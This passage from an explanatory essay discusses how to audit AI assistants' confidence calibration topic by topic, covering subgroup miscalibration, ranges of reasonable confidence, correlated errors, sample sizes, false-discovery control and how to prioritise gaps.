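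Calibrating each topic separately would help, but it can still hide opposite errors within a topic. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) examined answers with initial confidence above 90%. Within the same topic, a baseline method overestimated accuracy when the model's written reasoning expressed uncertainty and underestimated it when the reasoning didn't. Auditors can divide questions into finer groups, but each group then contains fewer answers to learn from.

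For many contested questions, people disagree about how much confidence the evidence warrants. Three careful researchers might put the chance that magnesium helps people sleep at 55%, 70% and 85%. An assistant can still avoid the worst errors. If the right figure lies somewhere in that range, stating 70% risks an excess Brier loss of at most 0.0225, compared with up to 0.16 for stating 95% and about 0.12 for stating 50%. The assistant can also give the range and explain why the researchers differ. Over time, developers could check how often claims with similar support held up in larger trials, though people will disagree about which claims are similar.

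Even if an assistant is perfectly calibrated, about ten of every hundred claims it rates at 90% will be false, and everyone who relies on it will be misled about the same ten. People who discuss a claim can also count the assistant's answer more than once by treating each other's agreement as independent evidence. Calibrated wording makes such mistakes easier to correct, because people who are 70% sure of something remain open to new evidence. Addressing the mistakes that remain requires advice from sources that make different errors, or at least a reminder that everyone is relying on the same source.

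### What an audit by topic would measure

An audit could test these points by sorting questions into topics, such as supplements, vaccines or crime, and putting them to each assistant in the words ordinary users choose. Where an answer key exists, the auditors would mainly take the confidence readers infer from the wording and subtract the share of answers that are correct. A positive result means the assistant sounds too sure. The auditors would also check whether hedged answers within each topic are more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

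For unsettled questions, a panel of researchers could set a range of reasonable confidence before seeing any answers. The audit would then count how often each assistant's confidence falls above or below that range. For questions about values, it could measure approval from each side, as Stray and colleagues did.

Measuring an assistant's accuracy on a topic would take a lot of questions. If the assistant is right about 80% of the time, 100 independent questions give an estimate accurate to within about 8 percentage points, and 400 give one accurate to within about 4. Repeating a question doesn't replace asking different ones.

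Testing many topics also produces false alarms. If a test covered 200 topics and the assistant were perfectly calibrated on all of them, about ten would still look miscalibrated by chance at the usual 5% standard of evidence. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examined existing methods that use AI to search for patterns in a model's behavior, and found that 40% to 95% of the patterns they reported were false. Adding a statistical filter lowered that rate to about 10% but also removed about a third of the true discoveries. Madras and colleagues designed a method that recovers more true patterns under the same limit on false ones.

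Developers would then have to decide which gaps to fix first. They could rank the gaps roughly by multiplying the square of each gap by the number of readers. A 10-point gap on a topic with 20 million readers causes more than twice the total loss of a 30-point gap on a topic with one million, before accounting for how serious the decisions are.

Finally, the audit should compare the signs of the gaps across assistants to find the topics on which assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini err in the same direction.
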